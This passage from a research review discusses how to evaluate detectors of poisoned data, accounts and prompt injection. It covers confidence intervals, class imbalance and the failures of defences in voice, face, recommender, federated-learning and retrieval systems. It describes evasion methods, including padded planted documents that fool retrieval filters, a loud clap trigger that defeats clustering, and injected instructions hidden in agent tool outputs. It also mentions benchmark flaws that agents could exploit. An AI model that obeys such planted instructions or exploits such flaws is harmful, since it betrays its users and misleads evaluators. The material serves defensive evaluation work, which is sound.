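The medical filter failed because it had learned to treat short documents as suspicious. When the researchers retrained it without document length as an input, it missed only 2.6% of the padded documents. A different type of model, trained on the same inputs as the original filter, missed none. The failure was therefore specific to one network, but other filters also depended on features of the original attack. TrustRAG went from missing no planted documents to missing 82.7%.

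Changing the threshold helps only if the filter still ranks documents well. In another version of the medical test, Kumar and Sahaym padded the planted documents and also removed the target question, which the attack normally copies into each one. The filter's ROC area fell to about 0.5, and no threshold could have made it useful. An operator can therefore use the area to help find out what went wrong, but only alongside the error rates at the threshold in use.

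Easy tests also make it impossible to compare ways of setting a threshold. Kumar and Sahaym tried three thresholds across 26 combinations of document collection and attack: a fixed threshold of 50%, one based on costs, and one that also considered how trustworthy each source was. In 12 combinations, all three gave the same decision on every document, mostly because the scores were so close to 0 or 1 that almost any threshold would have given the same results.

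The study is small, with 40 test questions per collection, and its best example is about the researchers' own filter. But few other studies report enough to show whether they have the same problem. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of such defences. Twelve gave no false positive rate at the threshold in use, and only one gave any measure of ranking.

### When the setting is not a threshold

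Some defences have no score to threshold, but other settings affect the same trade-off. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) defends a system that recognises spoken commands. In the main test, the attacker adds a quiet clap to 10% of the recordings in a large class of miscellaneous words and labels them "left". This poisons about 5,400 of the 85,511 training recordings. The system then classifies miscellaneous words as "left" whenever they come with a clap.

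The defence first trains a network to describe each recording without using its label, so false labels cannot affect the descriptions. It then groups similar recordings into clusters and discards any whose label is not the most common in its cluster. With fewer clusters, it discards more poisoned recordings but also more clean ones. With 1,000 clusters, it removed 99.78% of the poisoned recordings and 7.42% of the clean ones. That is about 5,900 clean recordings, slightly more than the number of poisoned ones.

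Two older methods did much worse in the same test. Spectral signatures removed 70.3% of the poisoned recordings but also 43.3% of the clean ones. Activation clustering removed only 4.2% of the poisoned recordings but 24.4% of the clean ones, which is worse than discarding recordings at random.

Thebaud and colleagues then added a second round of clustering, which reduced the loss of clean recordings to 5.5%. They cut it to 0.26% by assuming the attacker targets only one class and discarding suspicious recordings only from the class that seemed most affected. In the main test, this still removed 99.72% of the poisoned recordings.

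The assumption is risky when there are few poisoned recordings. In another test, the attacker poisoned 10% of a much smaller class, recordings of the word "no", and again labelled them "left". The one-class version of the defence picked the wrong class and left all the poisoned recordings in place, so the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time. When the defence could discard recordings from every class, the attack succeeded only 0.25% of the time. The one-class version did work when the attacker labelled recordings of "no" as "on" instead.

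Both versions of the defence failed when the attacker raised the clap's volume from 10% to 50%. Even when the defence could discard from every class, it removed only 0.02% of the poisoned recordings. Perhaps the loud clap made these recordings so similar that they formed their own clusters, where the false label was the most common. The defence still removed 5.8% of the clean recordings, almost the same as before, so an operator could not have detected the failure from the amount of clean data lost.

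## How many poisoned accounts does a test need, and in what proportion?

Recall is the fraction of poisoned accounts that a defence detects, so its uncertainty depends on how many poisoned accounts the test contains. A test with ten poisoned accounts among 100,000 measures recall no more precisely than a test with ten among 200.

### Confidence intervals for recall

Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook interval is recall ± 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall)/*n*), where *n* is the number of poisoned accounts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this formula works badly in small tests. If a detector catches every poisoned account, the interval has zero width, as if perfect recall were certain. In the paper's simulations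 with 100 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

They recommend the Wilson interval, among others. With *r* for the observed recall and *z* = 1.96:

- Centre = (*r* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)
- Distance from the centre to either end = *z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)

Li and colleagues evaluated their voice models on 1,166 LibriSpeech speakers, so poisoning 5% of them would give about 58 poisoned accounts. If Guardian caught 55 of the 58, the Wilson interval for its recall would be 0.86 to 0.98. The textbook interval would extend to 1.005, but recall cannot exceed 1.

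This example is only an illustration, because the study does not state how many poisoned accounts its recall of 0.952 is based on. No whole number of catches out of 58 rounds to 0.952, so the figure may combine results from several voice models.

The table shows intervals for different numbers of poisoned accounts, and how large a test must be to contain that many.

| Poisoned accounts | Caught | 95% interval for recall | Interval if half were caught | Test size at a 5% share | Test size at a 0.1% share |
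|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.60 to 0.98 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 58 | 55 | 0.86 to 0.98 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 1,160 | 58,000 |
| 100 | 95 | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| 400 | 380 | 0.92 to 0.97 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 8,000 | 400,000 |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many poisoned accounts. In the voice study's small VCTK test, the recall of 0.800 is consistent with four catches out of five, which would give an interval of 0.38 to 0.96.

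### Very low false positive rates

The same formula gives an interval for the false positive rate if *n* is the number of normal accounts. Tests usually contain plenty of these, but the interval can still be wide because a good detector may wrongly flag only a few. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, give the example of a rate of 0.1% measured on 10,000 normal cases, or ten errors. The Wilson interval is 0.05% to 0.18%. For a detector with 95% recall in a service where 0.1% of accounts are poisoned, precision could then be between 34% and 64%.

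Brabec and colleagues prove that the error in estimated precision depends on the relative errors in recall and the false positive rate. If both are within 10% of their measured values, precision is within ten percentage points of its estimate, whatever the poisoned share. An error of 0.05 percentage points is large for a false positive rate of 0.1%, because it is half of that rate.

A defence that wrongly flags none of *n* normal accounts may still have a false-positive rate of up to about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is *f* and the accounts are independent, the chance of no wrong flags is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*. The upper limit is therefore about 3% after zero errors in 100 accounts, and about 0.27% after zero errors in 1,108, the number of normal accounts in the example above. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a test needs about 3,000 normal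 accounts with no wrong flags.

### Accounts that share an attacker or a model

These formulas treat each account as a separate piece of evidence. But many of the poisoned accounts may contain the same attacker's voice, and all the embeddings may depend on one voice model or random seed. If that attacker happens to be easy to detect, the detector will catch all his accounts together.

Fogliato, Patil and Perona (*Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, 2023) study the same problem in face recognition. In one simulation, they used five images of each of 50 people and compared every pair of images, including more than 30,000 pairs that showed different people. Confidence intervals that treated these comparisons as independent were too narrow, and became less reliable as more people were added. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of people, but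 the independent evidence grows much more slowly.

They correct this by replacing *n* in the Wilson formula with an effective sample size:

- Effective sample size = *r*(1 − *r*) / variance of the estimate of *r*

Suppose researchers attack ten voice models, with 58 poisoned accounts in each, and average recall is 95%. If recall varies between models with a standard deviation of five points, the standard error of the average is 5/√10, or about 1.6 points. The effective sample size is about 190 instead of 580, and the 95% confidence interval widens from 93–96% to 91–97%.

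Another method is to resample whole clusters, meaning all the accounts that share a model. The researchers draw ten models at random from the ten they have, allowing repeats, and calculate recall on all the accounts of the models drawn. They repeat this several thousand times and take the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

A poisoned account also depends on both an attacker and a victim, and either may appear in several accounts. Fogliato and colleagues handle this kind of two-way dependence with the "double-or-nothing" bootstrap, which randomly gives each person a weight of 0 or 2 and weights each comparison by the product of the two people's weights.

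Resampling fails when a detector makes almost no errors, because a detector that catches everything also has perfect recall in every resample. Fogliato and colleagues therefore prefer the Wilson interval with an effective sample size. When there are no errors to estimate the variance from, counting clusters instead of accounts is a cautious choice. Ten models without a miss would give a lower limit of 72% for recall, compared with 99% for 580 independent accounts.

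Both methods need a reasonable number of clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that a standard correction for clustering still gave unreliable intervals on small datasets. If one attacker controls all the poisoned accounts, no correction can help, because the test contains no information about how recall varies between attackers.

### The sample sizes in a study of transcript scanners

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) works out sample sizes for a similar search for rare cases. The paper's scanners are language models that read transcripts of AI agents taking a test and flag flaws in the test, such as a correct answer left where the agent can find it.

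They first calculated how many transcripts a reviewer must check, without finding a flaw, to rule out a flaw rate of 5%. A reviewer who notices every flaw needs 59, which is close to the result of the 3/*n* rule. A reviewer who notices 80% of flaws needs about 75, and a scanner with 50% recall needs about 120. In general, if a check finds no flaws in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/(*n* × recall), provided that someone checks each flag and discards the false ones.

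Measuring a scanner's recall takes more work. Mohl and colleagues aimed for about 100 confirmed flaws, enough to measure a recall of 85% to within about seven points. (They give 8.5 points, but their lower limit of 77.8% is only about seven points below 85%.) If 10% of transcripts contain a flaw, people have to read about 1,000 to find 100 flaws.

To reduce the number of transcripts they had to read, the team reviewed a larger fraction of flagged transcripts than of unflagged ones. They still confirmed only 10 to 62 flaws of each of the four kinds they studied. For broken tools, the rarest kind, one scanner's recall was 0.74, with an interval of 0.42 to 1.00.

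That scanner had caught nine of the ten confirmed flaws, but its estimated recall was below 90% because the missed flaw came from the unflagged transcripts, of which the team had reviewed a smaller fraction. The missed flaw therefore represented more unreviewed transcripts, so the team gave it about three times the weight of a typical caught one. Anyone who finds poisoned accounts by checking mostly flagged ones needs the same correction, unlike researchers who create the poisoned accounts themselves and so know which ones they are.

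### A realistic mix or an enriched one?

Suppose a team can test 2,000 accounts and expects 0.1% of accounts in the real service to be poisoned. A realistic mix would contain two poisoned accounts, and if the detector caught both, the interval for recall would be 0.34 to 1. An enriched test might contain 400 poisoned accounts and 1,600 normal ones. A recall of 0.95 would have an interval of 0.92 to 0.97.

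The enriched test measures the false positive rate almost as precisely as the realistic one. For a rate of 5.7%, the interval is 4.7% to 6.9% with the enriched test's 1,600 normal accounts and 4.8% to 6.8% with the realistic test's 1,998.

If a test has the same proportion of poisoned accounts as the service, precision calculated directly from the test is correct for the service. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) recommends test data that resemble real conditions as closely as possible, but acknowledges that this is often impractical. If one case in 10,000 is positive, a realistic test needs about 10,000 labelled normal cases for each positive one. As an alternative, the paper proposes adjusting the measured precision to the real proportion of positive cases.

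Brabec and colleagues go further and advise against discarding data to obtain a realistic mix. They used an image classifier to find photos of agamas, a kind of lizard, which made up one in 1,000 photos in a standard collection. To estimate the precision if agamas made up 1% of the photos, they randomly discarded most of the other photos, leaving about 5,000, and repeated this 30 times. The 30 precision-recall curves varied considerably. Keeping every photo and converting the precision to a 1% share avoids this extra error.

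### Converting results to a realistic share

Researchers convert precision to its value at the real share of poisoned accounts by setting π to that share in the earlier formula and using the recall and false positive rate from the enriched test. They can calculate F1 and accuracy from the same three numbers. The next table shows the results for Guardian, with its reported recall of 0.952 and false positive rate of 0.057, and for the version without rebalanced training, with 0.266 and 0.006.

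| Poisoned share | Guardian: precision | F1 | Accuracy | Without rebalancing: precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 98% | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 47% | 0.63 | 0.94 | 70% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 0.94 | 4.2% | 0.07 | 0.99 |

Guardian's 94% precision applies to a test with equal numbers of poisoned and normal accounts, but not to a service where poisoned accounts are rare. If one account in 1,000 is poisoned, Guardian's accuracy barely changes, but the accuracy of flagging nobody rises from 50% to 99.9%.

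The share of poisoned accounts can even change which detector scores higher. Guardian has the higher F1 when more than about 1.4% of accounts are poisoned, and the version without rebalancing does below that. Brabec and colleagues show that rankings by area under the precision-recall curve can reverse in the same way. They recommend plotting these scores against the share of positives (here, poisoned accounts) instead of reporting them for one share.

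The conversion assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same when the share changes. This is reasonable if the share affects only how many poisoned accounts are on the list the detector checks. It may be wrong if a larger attack also changes the system that produces the detector's input, as the voice study's results for Deep Speaker on LibriSpeech suggest:

| Accounts poisoned in training | Guardian's recall | False positive rate |
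|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.981 | 0.031 |
| 5% | 0.952 | 0.057 |
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.058 |

In the first row, the attacker only swapped recordings at enrolment. Li and colleagues suggest that poisoning more training accounts leads the voice model to treat the two voices in an attacked account as more alike. If each figure came from a single test, with about 58 and 117 poisoned accounts, the difference between 0.952 and 0.910 could easily be due to chance. The rise in the false positive rate from 3.1% to 5.7% is harder to attribute to chance, unless the voice models vary a lot.

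An enriched test should therefore keep the attack itself at a realistic size. Researchers can attack several voice models, each with a small share of poisoned accounts, and pool those accounts for the test, much as Li and colleagues did to rebalance Guardian's training. The pooled accounts are clustered by model, so researchers have to allow for this when they calculate the intervals.

The conversion also fails for detectors that compare all the data with each other, such as TraceGuard, so these detectors need separate tests at each share.

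### Estimating an unknown poisoned share

Converting results to a realistic share requires knowing that share. An operator can try to estimate it from γ, the fraction of accounts that the detector flags. This fraction includes correct and wrong flags:

- γ = π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way:

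- π = (γ − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

If Guardian flags 8% of a service's accounts, the estimate is (0.08 − 0.057)/(0.952 − 0.057), or 2.6%. If it flags only 5%, the estimate is negative and is usually reported as zero.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models that grade answers and add a confidence interval. Its width depends on the number of accounts in the service, *N*, and on the numbers of normal and poisoned accounts used to measure the error rates, *n*₀ and *n*₁. Without their small-sample adjustments, and with *R* for recall and *F* for the false positive rate:

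- Standard error of π = √(γ(1 − γ)/*N* + (1 − π)² × *F*(1 − *F*)/*n*₀ + π² × *R*(1 − *R*)/*n*₁) / (*R* − *F*)

For a very large service, the first term becomes negligible. With 1,108 normal and 58 poisoned test accounts, the estimate of 2.6% has an interval of roughly 1.1% to 4.1%, however many customers the service has. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, so the test needs more normal accounts, not more poisoned ones. To measure the share to within 0.1 percentage points, a test of Guardian would need about 250,000 accounts known to be normal.

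The correction becomes unstable when recall is close to the false positive rate, because it divides by the difference between them. DeepSonar, the fake-speech detector, had a recall of 0.05 and a false positive rate of 0.065 on real voices. If it flagged 6% of accounts, the corrected estimate would be that a third of all accounts were poisoned.

The formula for estimating the share of poisoned accounts also fails if the error rates in the service differ from those in the test. Suppose Guardian's false positive rate is 5.7% in the test but 13.5% in the service, the same as its rate on the noisier VoxCeleb recordings. If no accounts were poisoned, Guardian would still flag 13.5% of them, and the formula would estimate that 8.7% were poisoned.

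Lee and colleagues point out that the correction remains valid when the share changes, as long as the error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how the correction can fail when the error rates differ. The paper compares the accuracy of two language models, using a third to grade their answers. On biology questions, one grader's recall minus its false positive rate was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the better model below the worse one on these questions, with high confidence. In a simulation with a gap of this size, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

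A safer method is to have people check a random sample of the service's own accounts. The PPI++ method, which Fiedler also tests, starts from the share of poisoned accounts found in such a sample and uses the detector only to refine it. If the detector flags a larger fraction of the whole service than of the sample, the estimate goes up. This method performed better in Fiedler's simulations when the grader was poor. It still needs a large sample when poisoned accounts are rare. If 0.1% of accounts are poisoned, a sample of 3,000 would contain only about three of them.

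### Testing at several shares

Since the real share of poisoned accounts is uncertain and the error rates may depend on it, researchers should test at several shares, for example 0%, 1%, 5% and 10%. At 0%, the test measures only false positives.

Testing a lower share of poisoned accounts requires attacking more models. With 1,166 evaluation accounts, a 5% share gives about 58 poisoned accounts per model, so two models provide more than 100. A 1% share gives about 12 per model, so reaching 100 takes nine models. A 0.1% share gives only about one, so researchers would need to attack roughly 100 models. For shares this low, conversion may be the only practical option. It is more trustworthy if recall and the false positive rate were steady across the shares the researchers tested.

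For each share of poisoned accounts tested, a paper should report how many poisoned accounts the detector caught and missed, and how many normal ones it flagged and left alone. Readers can then calculate the intervals and convert the results to the share they expect. The paper should also report how many attackers and models were involved, because the four counts don't show which accounts share an attacker or a model.

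## Do other tests with few malicious users show the same pattern?

In the voice study, the most accurate detectors missed most poisoned accounts. Researchers have run similar tests on face login, recommender systems and federated learning, in which many devices train one model together. In two of these fields, a detector caught no attackers but still scored well on honest users. Few of the papers give all four counts, so readers often have to work out the missing rates from other figures.

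### Face login

DEFEAT, a face-login defence by Cole and colleagues, is the predecessor of Guardian. It detects new accounts whose photos show two people, with a reported accuracy above 90%.

In Cole and colleagues' test, about two-thirds of the photos were infected. They took 200 people from the FEI photo collection and 158 from LFW, and divided each set into equal groups of victims, attackers and untouched users. They scored individual photos, and counted those of both victims and attackers as infected. Flagging every photo would have been 67% accurate, and flagging none 33%.

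With this mix, we can estimate recall from accuracy. Cole and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0% to 1.11%, so nearly all errors must be misses, and an accuracy of 90% implies a recall of about 85%. When the attacker had replaced close to half of a victim's ten photos, accuracy was above 99%, which implies a recall of at least 98%. With that recall and a false positive rate of 1.11%, precision would be 82% if 5% of photos were infected and 8% if 0.1% were. The corresponding figures for Guardian are 47% and 1.6%.

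There are two reasons to doubt that DEFEAT would do this well in practice. First, the LFW test had only about 53 untouched users, and several photos of one person are not independent evidence. Even if DEFEAT had wrongly flagged none of these users, its true false positive rate could be as high as 5.5%. Second, and more seriously, Cole and colleagues trained the detector on ten photos of each user and tested it on other photos of the same people. The detector may have partly learned which people were victims and attackers, which would not help it with new users.

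Cole and colleagues included a simple baseline, which the voice study lacked. It measures how far an account's embeddings are from one another and how close they are to those of other accounts. On FEI, where most photos have a plain white background, the baseline and DEFEAT were both 100% accurate against randomly chosen attackers. On LFW, where backgrounds vary, the baseline did worse than DEFEAT.

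### Voice login with two attacks at once

Mohammadi and colleagues combined the voice study's attack with a backdoor attack that added a high-pitched trigger to every recording from another 5% of accounts. Their system first searches for the trigger, then a neural network labels each account as legitimate, attacked or triggered.

Recall for attacked accounts was 0.95 on LibriSpeech and 0.94 on VoxCeleb, and precision was 0.76 and 0.68. Mohammadi and colleagues give no false positive rate for attacked accounts, but recall for legitimate accounts was 0.98 and 0.95, so the network wrongly flagged 2% and 5% of them as either attacked or triggered. On these numbers, the newer system is clearly better than Guardian, which wrongly flagged 5.7% and 13.5% and had a recall of only 0.831 on VoxCeleb.

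However, these numbers are hard to trust. The test had 204 VoxCeleb accounts, so a 5% share means about ten were attacked. Catching nine of ten gives a recall of 0.90 and catching all ten gives 1.00, so ten accounts can't produce a recall of 0.94, which requires at least 16 cases. Perhaps the researchers scored recordings instead of accounts, since they describe the 95% recall as applying to accounts in one place and to audio files in another.

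The VoxCeleb figures are also inconsistent. The precision for legitimate accounts is 0.96, so 4% of the accounts that the network labelled legitimate were not. But according to the recall figures, it missed only 6% of attacked accounts and 4% of triggered ones. If each attack affected 5% of accounts, the missed accounts would make up 0.5% of all accounts, and the precision for legitimate accounts would be above 0.99. No mix of the three groups fits all the published precision and recall figures.

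The attack may also have been easier to detect. The published algorithm picks the five replacement recordings for each account at random from all the attackers' recordings, so they could be of five different people. An account with six voices is probably easier to recognise than one with two, and would be less useful to any one attacker.

The false positive rates leave out part of the reviewers' work. The first stage sets aside accounts with ambiguous scores for people to inspect, and most of these are legitimate. It set aside 112 of 2,218 LibriSpeech accounts (5%) and 59 of 988 VoxCeleb accounts (6%).

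### Fake users in recommender systems

A recommender system suggests films or products to a user based on the ratings of people with similar tastes. In a shilling attack, someone who wants to promote a product creates fake users who rate ordinary items much as real users do, but also give the product a high rating. The poisoned accounts belong to the attacker, and the victims are real users who are recommended the product.

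*Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2021) presents GOAT, an attack in which a neural network generates realistic ratings. The paper compares GOAT with seven other attacks, using data from Douban, a Chinese film site, and Ciao, a British product-review site. The number of fake users ranged from 1% to 5% of the real ones. The Douban data has 2,848 real users, so 1% is about 28 fake ones.

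As with the attacked voice models, the system's ordinary performance showed little sign of the attack. Recommendation quality under GOAT stayed close to normal and sometimes improved, perhaps because the fake users' camouflage resembles real data.

Wu and colleagues then tried three detectors. With 1% fake users, one of them found none of the fake users on Douban. Another found hardly any on Ciao, whatever the share of fake users. Yet precision and recall for real users were above 95%. Even a detector that called every Douban user real would have 99% precision and 100% recall for them. For this reason, Wu and colleagues concentrate on the scores for fake users.

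Detection improved as the number of fake users grew, likely in part because the detectors had more examples to learn from. The detector that failed on Douban was semi-supervised, meaning it learned from both labelled and unlabelled users. Wu and colleagues trained it on four-fifths of the data at a time, with half the labels. With 1% fake users, this would leave about 11 labelled fake users among more than 1,100 labelled real ones. Guardian had a similar problem before Li and colleagues rebalanced its training data.

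Recall in these tests therefore tends to rise as the poisoned share grows, but in the voice study it was slightly lower at 10% than at 5%. Using results at one share to estimate results at another would be misleading here.

The fake users that escaped detection on Douban at 1% did little damage. When GOAT promoted ten films at once, each film reached the top-ten lists of an average of 1.6% of real users in the most affected recommender system. At 5%, the highest average was 7.7%. These results suggest that an attacker has to give up some strength to stay hidden.

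Huang (2023), in *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems*, tries to avoid this choice by using only one fake user. The three datasets have between 1,208 and 2,928 real users, so the poisoned share is 0.03% to 0.08%. Huang attacked seven recommender systems on each dataset and measured the hit rate, which is the fraction of real users who see the promoted item in their top 50. In 16 of the 21 tests, the single fake user achieved at least half the hit rate of the best rival attack with 50 fake users.

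Some of this success may not be due to the attack. In one test, the promoted items reached 48.1% of users with Huang's method, but 30.1% with a single fake user who rated items at random. One random user is unlikely to have such a large effect, so the items were probably already in many people's lists. Huang does not report what share of users the items reached without an attack, whereas Wu and colleagues chose items that were in nobody's list beforehand.

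The claim that the attack is invisible is also untested. Huang considers a single fake user too difficult to detect and reports detection results only for an attack with 50 fake users among 2,928 real ones. Huang may well be right about a single fake user, but researchers could check by repeating the attack many times with a different fake user each time. False positives would probably be the greater difficulty, since a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 29 real users in the largest dataset for the one fake user it might catch.

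### Malicious devices in federated learning

In federated learning, a server trains a model with many clients, which may be phones or organisations such as hospitals. In each round, the server sends the current model to some clients. They train it on their own data and return their changes, called updates, which the server combines. A malicious client can send a harmful update, so clients correspond to the accounts in the voice study.

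Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 papers on defences and identified six pitfalls in how researchers test them:

- About 30% of the papers used only MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which attacks do little damage anyway.
- About half gave all clients similar data, which makes malicious updates easier to recognise.
- About 40% used a slow training algorithm, which gives attackers more rounds in which to do damage.
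- Only 24% tested the large-scale setting, in which a few of many thousands of devices take part in each round.
- About 40% used simple attacks that other researchers had already found to be weak.
- Only 4% measured how well the final model worked for individual clients.

Most of these pitfalls make a defence look better than it is, but a slow algorithm can make it look worse.

Researchers in this field usually measure the final model's accuracy. Many defences have no recall or false positive rate because they never label a client as malicious or benign. For example, trimmed mean sorts the clients' values for each model parameter, discards the highest and lowest, and averages the rest, so it may discard some of a client's values and keep others.

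FLDetector does label clients. It predicts each client's next update from earlier ones and removes the group whose updates differ most from the predictions. Khan and colleagues tested it with their usual 20% malicious clients. On MNIST and a similar collection of clothing images, it caught every malicious client and removed no benign ones. On FEMNIST, which contains handwriting from real individuals, it removed nobody, so its recall and false positive rate were both zero.

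FLDetector flagged no users, just like the flag-nobody baseline. Khan and colleagues attribute this failure to the variety of the data. People's handwriting differs, so honest users' updates are further apart and a malicious one can go unnoticed among them. The same could happen in any service whose honest users vary more than those in the test.

A share of 20% is also unrealistic for large systems. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2021 that controlling so many devices would cost attackers too much. Khan and colleagues illustrate this with data from the programming site Stack Overflow, where each of about 342,000 users acts as a client, so an attacker with 20% of the clients would need more than 60,000 devices. The attack did serious damage at that share, but it had no effect at low shares, even though the server simply averaged the updates. Khan and colleagues put the limit for a low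 share at 5% in one passage and 2% in another.

A small share of malicious clients may still be harmful. The attack tried to make the model worse for everybody, while a targeted attack only has to change the model's behaviour in a few cases. The earlier work also found some effect on three other datasets when only 0.01% of clients were malicious.

Having many clients can rule out some detectors. In the Stack Overflow test, the server chose 50 clients in each of 1,500 rounds, so the average client took part only about 0.2 times. FLDetector needs several updates from the same client, so Khan and colleagues consider it unsuitable for such systems.

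*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 defences against 15 attacks on image classifiers. It measures the model's accuracy and the attack success rate, but not how many malicious or honest clients each defence excludes. The table shows some of its average results on MNIST for attacks that involve poisoned data, most of which plant backdoors.

| How the server combines updates | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
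|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 89.6% | 76.7% |
| Krum: uses the one update closest to its neighbours | 88.4% | 29.1% |
| RFA: uses a kind of median of the updates | 94.8% | 62.5% |
| FLTrust: favours updates similar to one from trusted data | 94.2% | 18.8% |

RFA gives the highest accuracy of the four, but most attacks succeed against it. Krum stops most attacks, though accuracy is lower than with no defence.

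Zhang and colleagues also combine the two measures in one score. They divide accuracy under attack by normal accuracy and add 1 minus the attack success rate. A perfect defence scores 2, but a defence that preserves accuracy and stops no attacks still scores 1.

Even the attack success rate does not show how a defence affects honest clients. A defence can stop an attack by ignoring every client with unusual data, and if there are few such clients, the model's overall accuracy will hardly change. To detect this, researchers would need to report how many honest clients the defence excluded, or how well the model works for each client.

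### Which numbers are comparable?

The table compares the main detection results. The last two columns for DEFEAT and the two-stage voice detector include estimates based on their other published scores.

| Detector and data | Unit scored | Poisoned share | Accuracy of flagging nobody | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFEAT, faces | photo | about 67% | 33% | at least 85% | 0% to 1.1% |
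| Guardian, LibriSpeech | account | 5% | 95% | 95% | 5.7% |
| Two-stage voice detector, LibriSpeech | account or recording | 5%, plus 5% triggered | 90% | 95% | 2% |
| Semi-supervised detector, Douban | user | 1% | 99% | 0% | below 5% |
| FLDetector, MNIST | client | 20% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| FLDetector, FEMNIST | client | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

These tests have different baselines, so the same accuracy can be good in one and poor in another. An accuracy of 90% is far above the baseline for DEFEAT, equal to it for the two-stage voice detector, and well below it on Douban.

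The units differ too, because DEFEAT's rates are for photos. Its rates for whole accounts would depend on how a service combined the verdicts on each user's photos, so Cole and colleagues' figures cannot show whether DEFEAT would wrongly flag honest customers more or less often than Guardian.

Attack success rates are even harder to compare. In the voice study, success means the attacker can log in to a victim's account. For Wu and colleagues, it means a place in someone's top ten; for Huang, a place in the top 50; and for Zhang and colleagues, a wrong label on an image.

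The consequences of flagging a user also differ. Deleting a fake shopper's account harms only the attacker, but suspending a poisoned voice account also locks out its owner. In federated learning, wrongly excluding a hospital may make the model worse for that hospital's patients. A false positive rate that is acceptable in one of these systems may therefore be far too high in another.

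## Do the scores hold for other attacks and other victims?

Recall measures how well a detector catches the attacks used in the test. It can be much lower against other attacks or other victims. The false positive rate also depends on which normal users the researchers included.

### How an average can hide a failure

If a test contains several types of attack, overall recall is a weighted average:

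- Overall recall = sum over all types of (share of the test's attacks × recall for that type)

The shares come from whoever built the test, and real attackers may choose differently.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) is an international standard for testing detectors of fakes, such as a mask shown to a camera. In one of its examples, with ten types of fake, one detector catches every fake of nine types and none of the tenth, so its recall is 90%. Another catches 85% of each type. According to the standard, the first detector is less secure, because an attacker who finds out about the tenth type can get past it every time. The first detector is better only if something else prevents attackers from using that type. By the formula, its recall drops below 85% once more than 15% of real attacks are of the tenth type.

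Real detectors have similar gaps. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 fake-face detectors from 45 developers. Several developers' detectors handled printed photos and flexible silicone masks well, but some other types of fake produced high error rates in every detector. All the types were publicly known, so the developers could have prepared for them.

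A test may also contain too few examples of an attack type to reveal a gap. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tests a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. One version caught 94.8% of 3,479 malicious records, apparently counting those it only referred for review. It missed seven of the 31 listed attack types completely, but each had a single record, so together they lowered overall recall by only 0.2 points. A single miss is also weak evidence about a type, since the Wilson interval for its recall runs from 0 to 79%.

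Even one type of attack can vary in strength. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) tests six detectors of false texts planted in a collection that a language model searches. Two of them had an ROC area of 0.999 with one planted text, but 0.46 with five. Both detectors measure contrast among the retrieved texts, and with five planted texts the model retrieved only poisoned ones, which probably left no contrast to measure.

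### Testing detectors on new kinds of data

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) studied how well the results of 15 prompt-injection detectors carry over from one dataset to another. Prompt injection differs from poisoning because the malicious text reaches the agent while it is working, not through training data. But these detectors also have to find harmful items among ordinary ones, so the same test method would suit poisoned accounts.

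Liu started with AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks that comes with the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded the 339 outputs, which contain no attacks. Liu then planted attacks in the simulated data, reran the calls, and labelled an output malicious if it had changed. The "matched" set uses three attack templates, and the "shifted" set uses five others.

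Two more datasets test a bigger change. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and Liu hid attacks in the shop's product names. BIPIA contains emails, tables and programming answers with inserted attacks.

The table gives results for seven of the detectors. To measure recall, Liu set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless items in the same set, which favours the detectors. The false positive rates are for the default threshold on data without attacks.

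| Detector | Recall, AgentDojo matched | Recall, AgentDojo shifted | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA | False positive rate, AgentDojo | False positive rate, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 87.9% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 83.9% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 79.4% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
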